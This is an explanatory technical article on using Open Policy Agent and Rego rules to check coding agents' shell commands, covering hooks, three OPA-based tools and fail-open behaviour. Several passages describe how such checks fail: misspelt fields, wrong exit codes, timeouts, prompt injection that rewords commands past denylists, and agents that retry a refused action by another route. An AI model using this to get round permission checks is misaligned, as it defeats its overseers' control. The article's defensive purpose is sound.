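# Policy-as-code for agent permissions: Rego rules and parsed shell commands

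## What is policy-as-code, and why apply it to an agent's shell commands?

Policy-as-code means writing rules about what software may do as text files in a formal language, so that a program can apply them and people can review, version and test them like any other source code. Companies took it up in the 2010s to control their cloud infrastructure. Developers now apply it to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a task. One tool for this is Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine that takes a set of rules and the facts about a request and returns a decision. Developers write the rules in Rego, a declarative language in which they state the conditions for a decision and the engine works out how to check them.

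Shell commands are the requests that matter most here. A shell is the program behind a terminal window. It reads a line of text and starts the programs that the line names. Through it, an agent can run tests, install packages, publish code and delete files, much as its user could. *Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for embedding coding agents in other software. The engine has a separate permission layer for shell commands because their side effects may be irreversible, whereas file edits can be undone within a session.

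### From the model's proposal to the shell

A language model only produces text. When a task calls for a command, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to use one of the agent's tools. Suppose a developer has asked for a bug fix and the next step is to run the project's tests. In simplified form the tool call looks like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "Bash",
  "command": "npm test",
  "description": "Run the test suite"
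}
```

The agent software around the model receives the request and runs its permission check. If the check passes, the software sends the string `npm test` to a shell, the shell runs npm, and the software returns the output to the model, which then proposes its next call. If the check fails, the shell never receives the string and the model gets a refusal instead.

The check therefore runs on the complete command text before any shell has interpreted it. *ParseGap* (2026) studied eight coding agents in production use and found that all of them pass approved command text to a system shell, seven by starting bash or sh as a child process. The shell then interprets the text by its own rules, regardless of how the checker parsed it.

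### Allow, ask and deny

The check returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask or deny. Allow lets the command run and deny refuses it. Ask holds the command until someone decides, usually the user, though some agents can let a second model decide. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ask for the call above shows the user the description and the command, and offers yes, no, or yes without further questions about `npm test`. Anthropic explains that if the user picks the last option, Claude Code saves a new rule in a settings file and applies it in later sessions. An answer can therefore change the policy as well as decide the call, and *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines that side effect as a security problem in its own right.

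An allowlist names the commands that may run without asking, and a denylist names those that must not run. If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary question, but a harmful command missing from a denylist may run, depending on what the agent does with commands that no rule covers. Claude Code asks about most of those, except for a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat`. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, the open-source agent OpenCode instead allows most actions inside the project folder and asks about a few exceptions, such as access to files outside it. When OpenCode runs with no person present, it denies any action it would otherwise ask about.

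Rules can also conflict. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a deny rule for every `aws` command blocks even an `aws` command that a narrower rule allows. OpenCode applies the last match in its list, so the same two rules may produce a different verdict there.

Permission rules provide enforcement that instructions to the model lack. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file, CLAUDE.md, in which a team can write "never push to the main branch". Anthropic notes that such instructions shape what the model attempts, while permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". EQTYLab's *Cupcake* (2025), an open-source tool that puts OPA in front of several coding agents, relies on the same distinction. EQTYLab describes agents as inconsistent at following rules, "especially as context grows". This is a vendor's claim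 and comes without figures, but the case for enforcement does not depend heavily on them. An instruction is only one part of the text that influences the model's output, while a rule is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input every time. However, a rule can only test something checkable. "Keep your changes relevant to the bug" works as an instruction but could not be written as a rule about command names.

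### Rules as code, apart from the program that enforces them

A coding agent's permission settings are already partly policy-as-code, since they are text that a team can keep in version control. The fuller idea comes from infrastructure software. *Policy as Code*, from HashiCorp, the company behind the infrastructure tool Terraform, contrasts it with policies that administrators set by clicking through a graphical interface. Clicks leave no history that a colleague can review, and often the only way to test the resulting policy is to attempt something it forbids. If the policy is meant to block file deletion, a failed test could delete files. When the rule is in a text file, an automated test can give it a made-up request and compare the verdict with the expected one. The team can also require a colleague's approval for changes to the rule, as it would for changes to a program.

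*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists "agentic action permissions and policy-as-code gates" among twenty mechanisms for governing deployed AI systems, and defines them as a declarative policy on which actions a model may take, under what conditions and with what arguments. Ansari rates the mechanism as deployable today and finds versions of it at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, much of what those vendors offer under this heading is schema validation, which checks that a tool call has the required fields and that each field has the right type. This does little for a shell tool, because a schema that requires the command to be a string accepts any command.

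Policy-as-code also separates deciding from enforcing. In the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, a policy decision point evaluates the policies to compute a decision, and a policy enforcement point carries it out when someone requests access. Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* gives the example of an API gateway, a server that receives requests on behalf of other services. The gateway queries the policy engine about each request, then forwards or rejects the request according to the answer. With a coding agent, the agent software is the enforcement point and the policy engine, OPA, is the decision point. Cupcake works this way. It intercepts the tool call through a hook (a program that the agent software calls at a fixed point), adds facts such as the current branch of the code repository, and passes everything to the Rego rules as JSON, a common text format for structured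 data. Besides equivalents of allow, ask and deny, it can return a warning or a modified command.

This separation lets several agents share one set of rules, and a security team can change a rule without waiting for a new release of any of them. It also means that OPA cannot enforce its own decisions. If the agent software does not query OPA, or ignores the result, the command runs. OPA can evaluate a request only from the data available to it. According to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the engine "is not tied to any particular domain model", so it has no built-in concept of a shell command, or of a dangerous one.

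Existing access policies don't help much with judging shell commands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical Rego policy for company data, which requires that the user has logged in with a second factor, the device has current patches, the user's role is on the list for the resource, and the time is within business hours. These conditions cover the user, the device, the resource and the time. The policy has no field for the action, which is most of what a policy for an agent's shell commands has to judge.

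### The parts of a shell command

Judging the action takes some vocabulary, and one short command has nearly all of it:

```sh
grep "TODO $(whoami)" notes.txt > mine.txt && wc -l mine.txt
```

It searches `notes.txt` for lines that contain the word TODO followed by the user's login name, saves them in a new file, and counts them.

| Part | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `grep`, `wc` | program | The first word of a command names the program to start |
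| `notes.txt`, `-l` | argument | The program receives these words; one that begins with a hyphen is usually an option |
| `"…"` | quote | Keeps a phrase with a space in it together as one argument |
| `$(whoami)` | substitution | The shell runs `whoami` and puts its output in this place |
| `> mine.txt` | redirection | Sends the output of `grep` to a file instead of the screen |
| `&&` | operator | Joins two commands; the second runs only if the first succeeds |

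A simple command is a program name with its arguments and redirections, optionally preceded by an assignment that sets a variable for that program only. *Simple Commands*, a section of the GNU Project's manual for the Bash shell, describes it as the kind of command people run most often, and most permission rules apply to commands of this kind. The line above contains three: `grep`, `wc`, and `whoami` inside the substitution. If the double quotes were single quotes, the line would contain only two and `whoami` would not run, because in The Open Group's shell standard (2024) single quotes make every character between them literal, while double quotes leave substitution active.

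According to the GNU Project's *Shell Operation*, Bash splits the text into words and operators, groups these into commands, and then fills in substitutions, sets up redirections and starts the program. A permission check can repeat the splitting and grouping on its own copy of the text. But it cannot determine what `whoami` will print without running it, so the final search phrase is still unknown when the check returns its verdict.

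### Honest mistakes and prompt injection

People ask command rules to guard against two rather different dangers, and a rule can be good against one and poor against the other.

The first is an honest mistake by the agent, such as naming the wrong folder when it means to clear a build folder, or publishing code before the tests have passed. The model writes the command undisguised, in the form most programmers would use, so a rule that covers that form will catch most cases. A refusal that gives a reason can help the agent correct its mistake. Cupcake's example is "Tests must pass before pushing".

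The second is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, perhaps in a source file, a bug report or a web page, steers it against its user's wishes. *ParseGap* bases its threat model on this, with an agent that reads untrusted files from a code repository before it proposes commands. An attacker may then be choosing the wording of the command, with time to study the rules and look for a form that the rules miss. A deny rule that recognises 99 of 100 ways to write some harmful command would be close to perfect against mistakes, but it may be worth very little against an attacker who needs only the hundredth way.

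Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule in Claude Code covers the form of a command that the model usually produces, but "isn't a security boundary around the program". For limits that don't depend on the command's text, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and networks that a running process can reach. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its demonstration rules, which block two file-removal commands, apply to calls that go through the agent's shell tool, and that a determined agent could reach the operating system by another route.

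Some cases fall between the two. Even with no attacker involved, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing so it can finish its task. A rule that assumes the usual form of a command is less likely to catch that second attempt.

### Command rules before agents

Administrators were writing rules about commands long before there were agents. Sudo is a Unix program that lets chosen users run commands with another user's powers, usually those of the all-powerful root account. Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote it around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to the Sudo project's *A Brief History of Sudo*. Its rules are kept in a file called sudoers, where one entry might let the operator account run backups and shut the machine down, and another might let a user run everything in a directory except shells. Until 1995, sudo and visudo,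 the editor for the rule file, had slightly different parsers, so they could in principle interpret the same rule differently. A contributor then replaced both parsers with a single grammar.

The current sudoers manual, which Arch Linux publishes online, warns that subtracting commands from a general permission is "generally not effective". It calls such restrictions "advisory at best", because a user can copy a forbidden program under a new name or start it from inside a permitted one. Once sudo has started a program, that program can run others. A denylist is therefore weak even against a human user who is determined to get around it.

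Restricted shells instead remove abilities from the shell itself. In restricted mode, Bash does not let users change directory or alter the list of directories it searches for programs. The GNU Project calls this mode only one component of a useful restricted environment. It advises administrators to give users access to only a few verified commands and to keep them from running scripts. It also says modern systems offer more secure options, such as containers.

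General policy engines were first used for servers and networks. HashiCorp's Sentinel engine brought policy-as-code to the enterprise versions of Terraform and three sister products (InfoQ, 2017). Open Policy Agent (OPA) dates from the same period, and its *Introduction* lists its uses as microservices, API gateways, software build and release pipelines, and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. OPA's creators have since joined Apple, a heavy user of the engine. The project's announcement of the move describes a decade of work on OPA, which remains open source.

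In these settings, infrastructure tools turn their plans into manifests, and NIST's *DevSecOps for a Microservices-based Application with Service Mesh* notes that these are generally in a neutral format such as JSON. A rule about where a server may run can refer directly to the field that holds its region. An agent's shell command, however, arrives as one string, and another program must parse it before a Rego rule can refer to the program name or arguments.

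## How does Open Policy Agent turn Rego rules into a decision?

A program gets a decision by sending OPA a JSON document of facts about the request and a query that names the rule to evaluate. Rules refer to the JSON document as `input`, and to data that stays loaded between requests, such as a staff list, as `data`. OPA works out the rule's value and returns it as JSON.

A policy for booking meeting rooms is small enough to evaluate by hand. The stored data lists the rooms:

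```json
{"rooms": {"studio": {"seats": 8}, "hall": {"seats": 40}}}
```

The policy has one rule and a default:

```rego
package booking

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "book"
    room := data.rooms[input.room]
    input.people <= room.seats
}
```

The `package` line puts the rules in a namespace, so another policy can have its own `allow`. In the rule, `==` compares two values and `:=` names a value. `allow` is true if all three lines between the braces hold.

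To ask about a booking, a program can send an HTTP request to the path `/v1/data/booking/allow` with this body:

```json
{"input": {"action": "book", "room": "studio", "people": 6}}
```

Here is the evaluation for that request, and for a second one that differs only in the number of people:

| Line of the rule | 6 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| `input.action == "book"` | holds | holds |
| `room := data.rooms[input.room]` | `room` is `{"seats": 8}` | `room` is `{"seats": 8}` |
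| `input.people <= room.seats` | 6 ≤ 8 holds | 12 ≤ 8 does not hold |
| Value of `allow` | `true`, from the rule | `false`, from the default |

OPA answers `{"result": true}` to the first request and `{"result": false}` to the second. The `false` comes from the default line, because the rule produces no value when its third line does not hold. Without the default line, `allow` would have no value for the second request. According to Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA*, the server would return the usual success code with an empty object, `{}`.

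### Conditions, alternatives and messages

Open Policy Agent joins the lines of a rule body with AND, and joins rules that have the same name with OR. Its *Policy Language* documentation summarizes a rule as "rule-name IS value IF body", where the value defaults to `true`.

Newcomers easily confuse separate rules, where satisfying one is enough, with conditions inside a single rule, which must all hold. *Exploring Rego* (Bristowe, Fenton and Allford, 2026) gives the example of a video shop where a 16-year-old wants to rent a film rated 18. The first policy has three one-line `allow` rules, for an active membership, a copy in stock and a sufficient age. It permits the rental because the membership alone satisfies one of the rules. The policy refuses the rental when the same conditions are inside one pair of braces.

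Alternative rules make a policy easy to extend, because a new permission needs only a new rule, with no changes to the old ones. But one careless `allow` rule can permit too much, even if every other rule is strict.

The names `allow` and `deny` have no built-in meaning in Rego. An older edition of Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the policy author decides which takes precedence, and that the order of statements makes no difference. A Rego author therefore has to write out the deny-first order that Claude Code applies automatically. In an example from abi-core's *Policy Development*, a guide to writing rules for a framework of cooperating agents, one rule allows the finance agent to execute trades, and a separate `deny` rule covers trades of 50,000 or more. Because nothing connects the two rules, a program that queries only `allow` gets `true` for a trade of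 60,000.

Permission policies usually give `deny` a set of messages as its value, built with the keyword `contains`:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some guest in input.guests
    not guest.badge
    msg := sprintf("%s has no visitor badge", [guest.name])
}

default decision := false

decision if {
    allow
    count(deny) == 0
}
```

OPA evaluates the `deny` rule for every guest and collects a set of messages, one for each guest without a badge, so the requester learns all the reasons at once. The set appears as an array in the JSON result. The `decision` rule then gives `deny` precedence. It counts the messages instead of using `not deny` because `not` succeeds only on something false or undefined, and an empty set is neither. With `not deny`, the policy would refuse every booking.

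A policy with three verdicts might instead use a rule whose value is the string `"allow"`, `"ask"` or `"deny"`. The rule can have only one value at a time, so OPA returns an error if two definitions both apply and give different values. Policy writers can avoid this conflict by chaining the definitions with `else`, which makes OPA stop at the first match. Open Policy Agent recommends this for policies ported from order-sensitive systems such as firewalls, and advises using it sparingly elsewhere.

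### "Some", "every" and "not"

`some guest in input.guests` holds if at least one guest satisfies the lines that follow. This causes trouble when the author means all of them. Suppose a booking is acceptable only if no guest works for a company called Acme:

```rego
# Wrong: true if any one guest is from elsewhere
acceptable if {
    some guest in input.guests
    guest.company != "Acme"
}

# Right
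acceptable if {
    every guest in input.guests {
        guest.company != "Acme"
    }
}
```

With one guest from Acme and one from another firm, the first version is true, because OPA needs only the second guest to satisfy it. (The two versions are alternatives for the author. In one file they would be joined by OR, and the wrong one would win.)

`every` can also cause mistakes because it holds for an empty list. A meeting with no guests passes, as it should. But a rule that allows publication if every reviewer has approved would also allow a document with no reviewers, unless the author adds a line requiring at least one.

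`not` reverses a condition, so `not guest.badge` holds when `guest.badge` is false or undefined. Another line must specify which values `guest` can take, as the `some` line does above. Otherwise OPA rejects the policy, because it would have no finite list of guests to check.

### Datalog and the ban on recursion

Rego's style of searching for values that satisfy a rule comes from Datalog, a decades-old logic language for querying data. OPA's developers extended it to nested documents such as JSON. As in Datalog, the same rule supports two kinds of query. If a rule defines the set of rooms with a projector, a program can use it to check whether the studio is in the set or to retrieve the whole set.

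Datalog also allows recursive rules, which refer to themselves directly or through other rules, but the Rego compiler rejects them. Recursion always ends in classical Datalog because rules can only recombine values already in the data, and they eventually run out of new combinations. Rego has arithmetic and string functions that create new values, so a recursive rule could run forever. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* gives termination as the reason for the ban.

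This guarantee is valuable for a permission check because no input, even a hostile one, can make the policy loop forever. Nested searches over a large input can still take a long time, and Open Policy Agent's *CLI Reference* lists the time limit for command-line evaluation as unlimited by default.

Because Rego forbids recursion, a rule cannot by itself follow links to an arbitrary depth. RelationalAI, whose query language Rel permits recursion, lists this as one of recursion's uses. For example, a policy might let anyone above an employee in the management chain approve that employee's bookings. The natural definition of "above" is recursive, since a person is above the employee if they manage the employee or manage someone who is above the employee. A Rego author has to write out a fixed number of levels or use a built-in function such as `graph.reachable`, which follows the links outside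 the rule language. Another built-in, `walk`, visits every part of a nested document, which covers many cases where a policy has to search a tree.

The compiler also rejects some harmless rules. For example, it rejects `data[input.path]` because `input.path` could be the name of the policy's own package. Putting a fixed name first, as in `data.rooms[input.room]`, solves the problem.

### Undefined values

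A misspelt field name in a Rego rule usually produces no error. The reference is undefined, meaning it has no value, which is different from being `false` or `null`. Any comparison with an undefined value, even with `!=`, is also undefined, so the line containing it fails and the rule does not apply.

How much harm this does depends on what the rule is for. Suppose the booking program sends a field called `room_type`, and the author of the policy remembers it as `room_kind`:

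```rego
deny contains "Labs need a safety officer's approval" if {
    input.room_kind == "lab"
}
```

This rule never fires, so people can book labs freely. The Open Policy Agent documentation has a similar example from Kubernetes. A rule is meant to reject software images from outside a trusted registry, but it refers to `kind.kinds` where the field is `kind.kind`. Given a request with two offending images, OPA returns an empty list, as it would for a request with no violations. With the extra letter removed, OPA returns two messages.

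The same mistake in an `allow` rule causes a refusal, provided the default is `false`. The refusal is inconvenient but safe, and people usually notice the mistake quickly because somebody cannot book a room and complains. Nobody complains about a broken `deny` rule, because everything appears to work.

Negation turns this around. An author who writes `allow if not input.user.suspended` has made a rule that fires for every request without a `suspended` field. The table gives the result when `input.x` is missing and no other rule applies:

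| Condition | In an `allow` rule | In a `deny` rule |
|---|---|---|
| `input.x == "a"` | does not fire; request refused | does not fire; request passes |
| `input.x != "a"` | does not fire; request refused | does not fire; request passes |
| `not input.x == "a"` | fires; request passes | fires; request refused |
| `not input.x` | fires; request passes | fires; request refused |

So a default of no protects an `allow` rule only as long as its conditions ask for something to be present.

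An undefined value in a rule's message can also stop the rule from firing. In the visitor-badge rule above, `sprintf` puts the guest's name into the message. If a guest has neither a badge nor a name, `sprintf` has an undefined argument, so the line does not hold and the rule lets the guest in. Open Policy Agent now recommends string interpolation for this reason. With `$"{guest.name} has no visitor badge"`, the message contains `<undefined>` in place of the name, and the rule still fires.

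Errors inside built-in functions have the same effect. If a `deny` rule uses `to_number` to convert the number of people from text, and the text is "a dozen", the conversion fails and the rule does not fire. OPA used to stop the whole evaluation in such cases. The developers changed this because people kept passing unchecked input to built-in functions, according to NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v0.25.0*, a copy of the release notes. The strict built-in errors option restores the old behaviour, which seems the better choice for a policy that relies on `deny` rules because the caller at least learns that something went wrong.

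When a Rego rule refers to a field that is missing from the input, the rule usually doesn't fire, and it gives no error. Some guides for agent policies present this as a convenience. *The input schema*, from the documentation for agentjail, a tool that checks agents' tool calls against Rego rules, covers it under the heading "Writing rules that are safe to fail". The advice is sound for fields that only some tools have, because a rule about file paths should not fire on a call that involves no file. But agentjail's examples are `deny` rules, and a misspelt field name in a `deny` rule would let the call through.

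Policy authors have a few ways to catch the problem. They can give OPA a schema, a description of the fields that the input may contain. OPA then reports the Kubernetes mistake before any request arrives, and lists `kind` and `version` as the names it expected. The schema only checks the policy, however. It does not check that real requests match, so a required field needs a rule as well:

```rego
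deny contains "The request gives no room type" if not input.room_type
```

Testing each `deny` rule with a request it should refuse will catch both misspellings and failed messages. Misspelt rule and variable names are less of a worry because the compiler normally rejects names that aren't defined.

The calling program has to handle undefined results too. If it misspells the rule's name in its query, the server returns the same successful but empty response as for a missing default. A caller that refuses only on an explicit `false` would let the request through. The safe test is whether the result is exactly `true`, which the `Allowed` helper function in OPA's Go library checks.

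### Older and newer syntax

Many published policies do not compile in current versions of OPA because version 1.0, released in December 2024, began requiring the keyword `if` before a rule body and `contains` in a rule that builds a set.

| Before 1.0 | Since 1.0 | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `allow { … }` | `allow if { … }` | `true` when the body holds |
| `deny[msg] { … }` | `deny contains msg if { … }` | a set of messages |

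Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* explains that the old syntax was ambiguous. `a.b { true }` created a set containing `"b"`, while `a.b.c { true }`, which looks like the same rule one level deeper, created an object. The developers made the first form an error because changing its meaning would have changed the results of existing policies without warning.

The `import` lines at the top of a Rego file help to date it. Files that import names beginning with `future.keywords` follow the practice from before Open Policy Agent 0.59, and files that import `rego.v1` were written to prepare for version 1.0. Neither import has been necessary since 1.0.

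agentjail's examples use the old `deny[msg] { … }` form, which OPA 1.0 rejects unless someone turns on its compatibility mode. HashiCorp's *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors* deals with the same failure among Terraform users, and suggests pinning OPA to version 0.61.0 until they have rewritten their rules. An error of this kind is hard to miss. The halfway form in abi-core's guide, `deny["Amount exceeds maximum allowed"] if { … }`, is more awkward because it compiles. Without `contains`, it creates an object that has the message as a key and `true` as the value. Counting the entries still works, but a program that loops over the values to show the reasons for a refusal will show the word "true".

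OPA includes tools for converting old policies. `opa check --v0-v1` finds rules that would fail under the new syntax, and `opa fmt --write --v0-v1` rewrites files to use it. The `--v0-compatible` option lets current versions of OPA accept old rules until they are converted.

### Ways to run OPA, and how fast it is

OPA can run as a command-line program, a server, or a library inside a Go program. It can also compile a policy to WebAssembly, a portable binary format that programs in many languages can load.

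| Way of running | Preparation of the policy | To change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | at every call | replace the file |
| Server | once, when it loads | update OPA alone |
| Go library | once, in the host program | reload it, if the host program supports that |
| WebAssembly | in advance, by compiling | compile and load a new module |

The command line suits tests and occasional checks. With the `--fail` option, `opa eval` signals an error when the result is undefined. But `false` is a defined result, so the command reports success even when the policy refuses a request, and a script has to read the output to detect the refusal.

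Open Policy Agent describes its server as the most common choice, but ranks it behind the Go library and WebAssembly for speed. Programs in any language can query the server over HTTP, and since version 1.0 it accepts connections only from its own machine by default. Open Policy Agent's *What is WebAssembly (Wasm)?* notes that compiled policies lack some built-in functions, such as the one that makes web requests, so the host program has to supply them. Compiled policies also lack the strict option for built-in errors.

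Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* gives sample timings for a small policy that looks up a user's role. In one command-line run, loading, parsing and compiling the policy took about 2.9 milliseconds, and evaluating it took 0.44 milliseconds. With the policy already prepared, a benchmark of 27,295 evaluations averaged about 45 microseconds each, and the slowest took a third of a millisecond. The machine is unspecified, and a longer policy with nested searches would take more time. But a language model usually needs seconds to produce its next tool call, so an agent's user would be unlikely to notice the check. *5 OPA Deployment Performance Models for Microservices*, from Styra, the company that created OPA, attributes most of the delay in practice to the network between the program and the engine, which is a reason to run the server on the same machine as the agent.

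Adding rules doesn't have to slow evaluation much, because OPA indexes simple comparisons such as `input.action == "book"` and uses the index to skip rules that cannot apply to the current request. Memory is also unlikely to be a constraint, since a policy for one team's agents might have a few dozen rules, and 10,000 access rules take up about 130 megabytes.

If OPA wrongly skips a `deny` rule because of an error in the index, it gives no warning, just as it gives none when a rule contains a misspelt field. In March 2026 the developers withdrew a change to the index that had caused "unexpected lookup failures for some users", according to NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.14.1*. By about the start of July they had reached version 1.18.2, roughly one minor version a month. A team that relies on OPA for refusals would do well to pin its version and rerun its policy tests before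 upgrading.

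## How is a policy engine connected to a coding agent?

A policy engine usually connects to a coding agent through a hook, a program that the agent software calls before running a tool. The hook receives the tool call as JSON, gets a decision from OPA and returns it in a form the agent software can act on. Cupcake, agentjail and pi-opa-net, the three OPA-based tools described below, all work with Claude Code's hooks. In Crush, another coding agent, a hook can block a call by exiting with code 2, as it can in Claude Code.

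### One call through a hook

Suppose an agent has finished work on a library and proposes `npm publish`, which would upload the package to a public registry. The team wants only its release pipeline to do that. Before running the command, Claude Code starts the hook and writes the following to its standard input, here with a few fields left out:

```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
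  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm publish",
    "description": "Publish the package"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines `PreToolUse` as the point after the model writes a tool call and before Claude Code runs it. `cwd` is the folder the agent is working in, and `permission_mode` shows how readily Claude Code asks the user for approval.

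This Rego rule refuses the call. It compares the whole command text, which is enough to show the connection but too crude for real use:

```rego
package agent

deny contains "Only the release pipeline publishes packages" if {
    input.tool_name == "Bash"
    input.tool_input.command == "npm publish"
}
```

A short script can translate between this JSON and the format of OPA's server:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
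set -o pipefail

reasons=$(jq '{input: .}' |
  curl --silent --fail --max-time 2 --json @- \
    http://localhost:8181/v1/data/agent/deny |
  jq -r '.result | join("; ")') || {
    echo "The policy check failed" >&2
    exit 2
}

if [ -n "$reasons" ]; then
  echo "$reasons" >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The first `jq` puts the JSON under `input`, `curl` sends it to OPA, and the second `jq` joins any messages into one line. For `npm publish`, OPA returns the message from the rule. The script prints it to standard error and exits with code 2, which makes Claude Code cancel the call and pass the message to the model. For `npm test`, OPA returns an empty array, so the script prints nothing and exits with 0. If OPA is down, or returns `{}` because the package name is wrong, the pipeline fails and the script refuses the command.

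An exit code of 0 with no output doesn't approve anything. It means that the hook has no decision to report, and Claude Code goes on to its own rules and prompts. To give another verdict, the hook exits with 0 and prints a JSON object:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "ask",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Publishing needs a person's approval"
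  }
}
```

`permissionDecision` can also be `"allow"`, `"deny"` or `"defer"` (which postpones the call). The JSON object must be the only thing on standard output. If the user's shell profile prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores any `"deny"` inside it. Exit code 2 is therefore the more reliable way to refuse a call. agentjail prints a JSON denial and also exits with 2, and Claude Code then takes the reason from the JSON.

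### Exit codes, timeouts and missed calls

Most types of hook failure let the command continue. In the table, "continues" means the call goes on to Claude Code's own rules and prompts.

| What the hook does | By default | With `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | continues | continues |
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid verdict | the verdict applies | the verdict applies |
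| Exits with 0 and prints malformed JSON | continues, with an error notice | blocked |
| Exits with 2 | blocked | blocked |
| Exits with another code and no JSON | continues, with an error notice | blocked |
| Cannot start | continues, with an error notice | blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit | continues | blocked |

The most likely mistake is to expect exit code 1 to block a command, because Unix programs conventionally use it to signal failure. A script that crashes, or that uses `exit 1` to mean "refuse", doesn't stop the command. Anthropic warns about this and says policy hooks should use exit code 2, which blocks the call even if the hook also prints `"allow"`.

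By default, a command hook times out after ten minutes. A stalled hook would hold up the agent for that long, and then the call would continue as if there were no hook. A policy hook should have a much shorter limit and set `onFailure: "block"`, which requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. To test this, Anthropic suggests pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist, asking the agent to run `ls`, and confirming that Claude Code blocks the command.

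Claude Code can also send the JSON to a web address instead of starting a program. To block an action, the server has to return a status in the 200 range with the denial in the response body. Claude Code treats any other status as a broken hook, so a 403 error, which many web services use to refuse a request, would not block the action.

A hook checks only calls to tools whose names match its pattern, called a matcher. On Windows, Claude Code may run commands through a PowerShell tool, which a matcher for `Bash` alone doesn't cover, so Anthropic recommends matching both. Hooks from settings files also run for subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. However, they don't run when a user mentions a file in a prompt and Claude Code inserts its contents, because this involves no tool call.

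### Three OPA-based tools

The script above is enough for one team with a few rules. The published tools add facts for the rules to use, faster evaluation or better records. They differ most in what they pass to Rego.

Cupcake compiles policies to WebAssembly and evaluates them inside its own program, so it needs no OPA server. EQTYLab first tried to monitor agents from the operating system, but dropped that approach in April 2025, when it asked Anthropic to add hooks to Claude Code. Cupcake's most useful feature is that it adds facts, called signals, to each request. A `git push` command often names no branch and pushes the current one, so the command text doesn't show whether it affects the main branch. With the current branch as a signal, a rule can refuse the push from main and allow it from other branches. But if Cupcake can't read the branch, a `deny` rule that compares it with `"main"`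 won't fire.

Cupcake can also modify a command, for instance by adding a safety option, in two agents, Claude Code and Factory AI. Modifying a command correctly is harder than refusing it, because the policy needs to know where each simple command begins and ends. For example, a policy might append `--dry-run` to `npm publish` so that npm goes through the steps without uploading the package. If it appends the same option to `npm publish && git push`, the option applies to `git push` instead, so npm still publishes the package and git only simulates the push.

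Using one set of rules for every agent is also difficult in practice. Cupcake keeps separate policy folders for Claude Code, Cursor, Factory AI and OpenCode because each sends events in its own format. A team can share the reasoning behind its rules between agents, but it may have to write the rules more than once.

agentjail splits the work between a small hook program and a background process that keeps OPA loaded. The hook forwards each call over a local socket and, by agentjail's figures, gets a verdict in under 5 milliseconds. The installer currently supports only Claude Code on macOS. Any `deny` rule that fires blocks the call, an `ask` rule prompts the user if no `deny` rule fires, and everything else goes through. The rules that come with it cover sensitive folders, destructive commands and publishing, and users can add rules but can't switch off the core ones.

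agentjail passes the command to Rego as one raw string, so Rego rules search the text with functions such as `contains`. agentjail's documentation uses `input.tool` on the policy model page but `input.tool_name` on the input format page. If agentjail sends only `input.tool_name`, a `deny` rule copied from the policy model page will never fire.

pi-opa-net, a command checker written for the coding agent Pi, parses the command before OPA evaluates it. For `git stash pop`, the rules receive the program `git`, the subcommand `stash` and the argument `pop`. They also receive a field called `parse_confidence`, with the value `full`, `partial`, `regex-only` or `failed`. The tool tries a proper parser first and falls back on text patterns if that doesn't work, and the field records which of these produced the result. A cautious author can use it in a rule:

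```rego
deny contains "The command could not be fully parsed" if {
    not input.parse_confidence == "full"
}
```

Because of the `not`, the rule also fires when the field is missing. Even `full` is only the parser's own assessment, and a parser can misread a command without detecting the error.

pi-opa-net produces a full record for each decision, whether it allows or denies. The record names every rule that fired, includes a fingerprint of the rule file and states whether the verdict came from OPA at all. This makes it possible to find out months later why a command ran. An agent's ordinary log might show only that it did.

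| | Cupcake | agentjail | pi-opa-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| How OPA runs | compiled to WebAssembly | in a background process | as a new process for each check |
| What the rules receive | the event, plus signals | the event, with the raw command | program, subcommand, arguments, confidence |
| Verdicts | allow, modify, warn, require review, block | allow, ask, deny | allow, deny |

pi-opa-net's input is the best starting point of the three for judging shell commands. A tool could combine it with Cupcake's signals, which supply facts that no parser could.

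### Failing open and failing closed

When a check breaks, it either fails open and lets the command through, or fails closed and blocks the command. Both agentjail and pi-opa-net fail open by default. agentjail is designed this way so that infrastructure trouble doesn't silently interrupt the agent's work, and users are advised to watch its status and logs. The stated aim of pi-opa-net is to "never brick the shell", meaning that a missing OPA program should not leave the agent unable to run anything.

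agentjail's *Releases* describes the background process as failing closed, which seems to contradict this. The two statements concern different faults. If the background process receives a call but can't evaluate it, it denies the call. If the hook can't reach the background process, the hook allows it.

The risk of failing open depends on whether the danger is honest mistakes or an attacker. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day, one check in 1,000 fails, and the policy would refuse one command in 500. A check then fails about every five days, and a command that the policy should have stopped runs about once in seven years. A company with 100 such agents would have one roughly every 25 days. That may be tolerable for honest mistakes, but the calculation assumes that failures and harmful commands are unrelated. An attacker who can make the check fail, perhaps by overloading the machine,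 can time a harmful command to coincide with the failure. pi-opa-net starts a new OPA process for each command and gives up after 250 milliseconds, so a heavy build could cause a series of failures even without an attacker.

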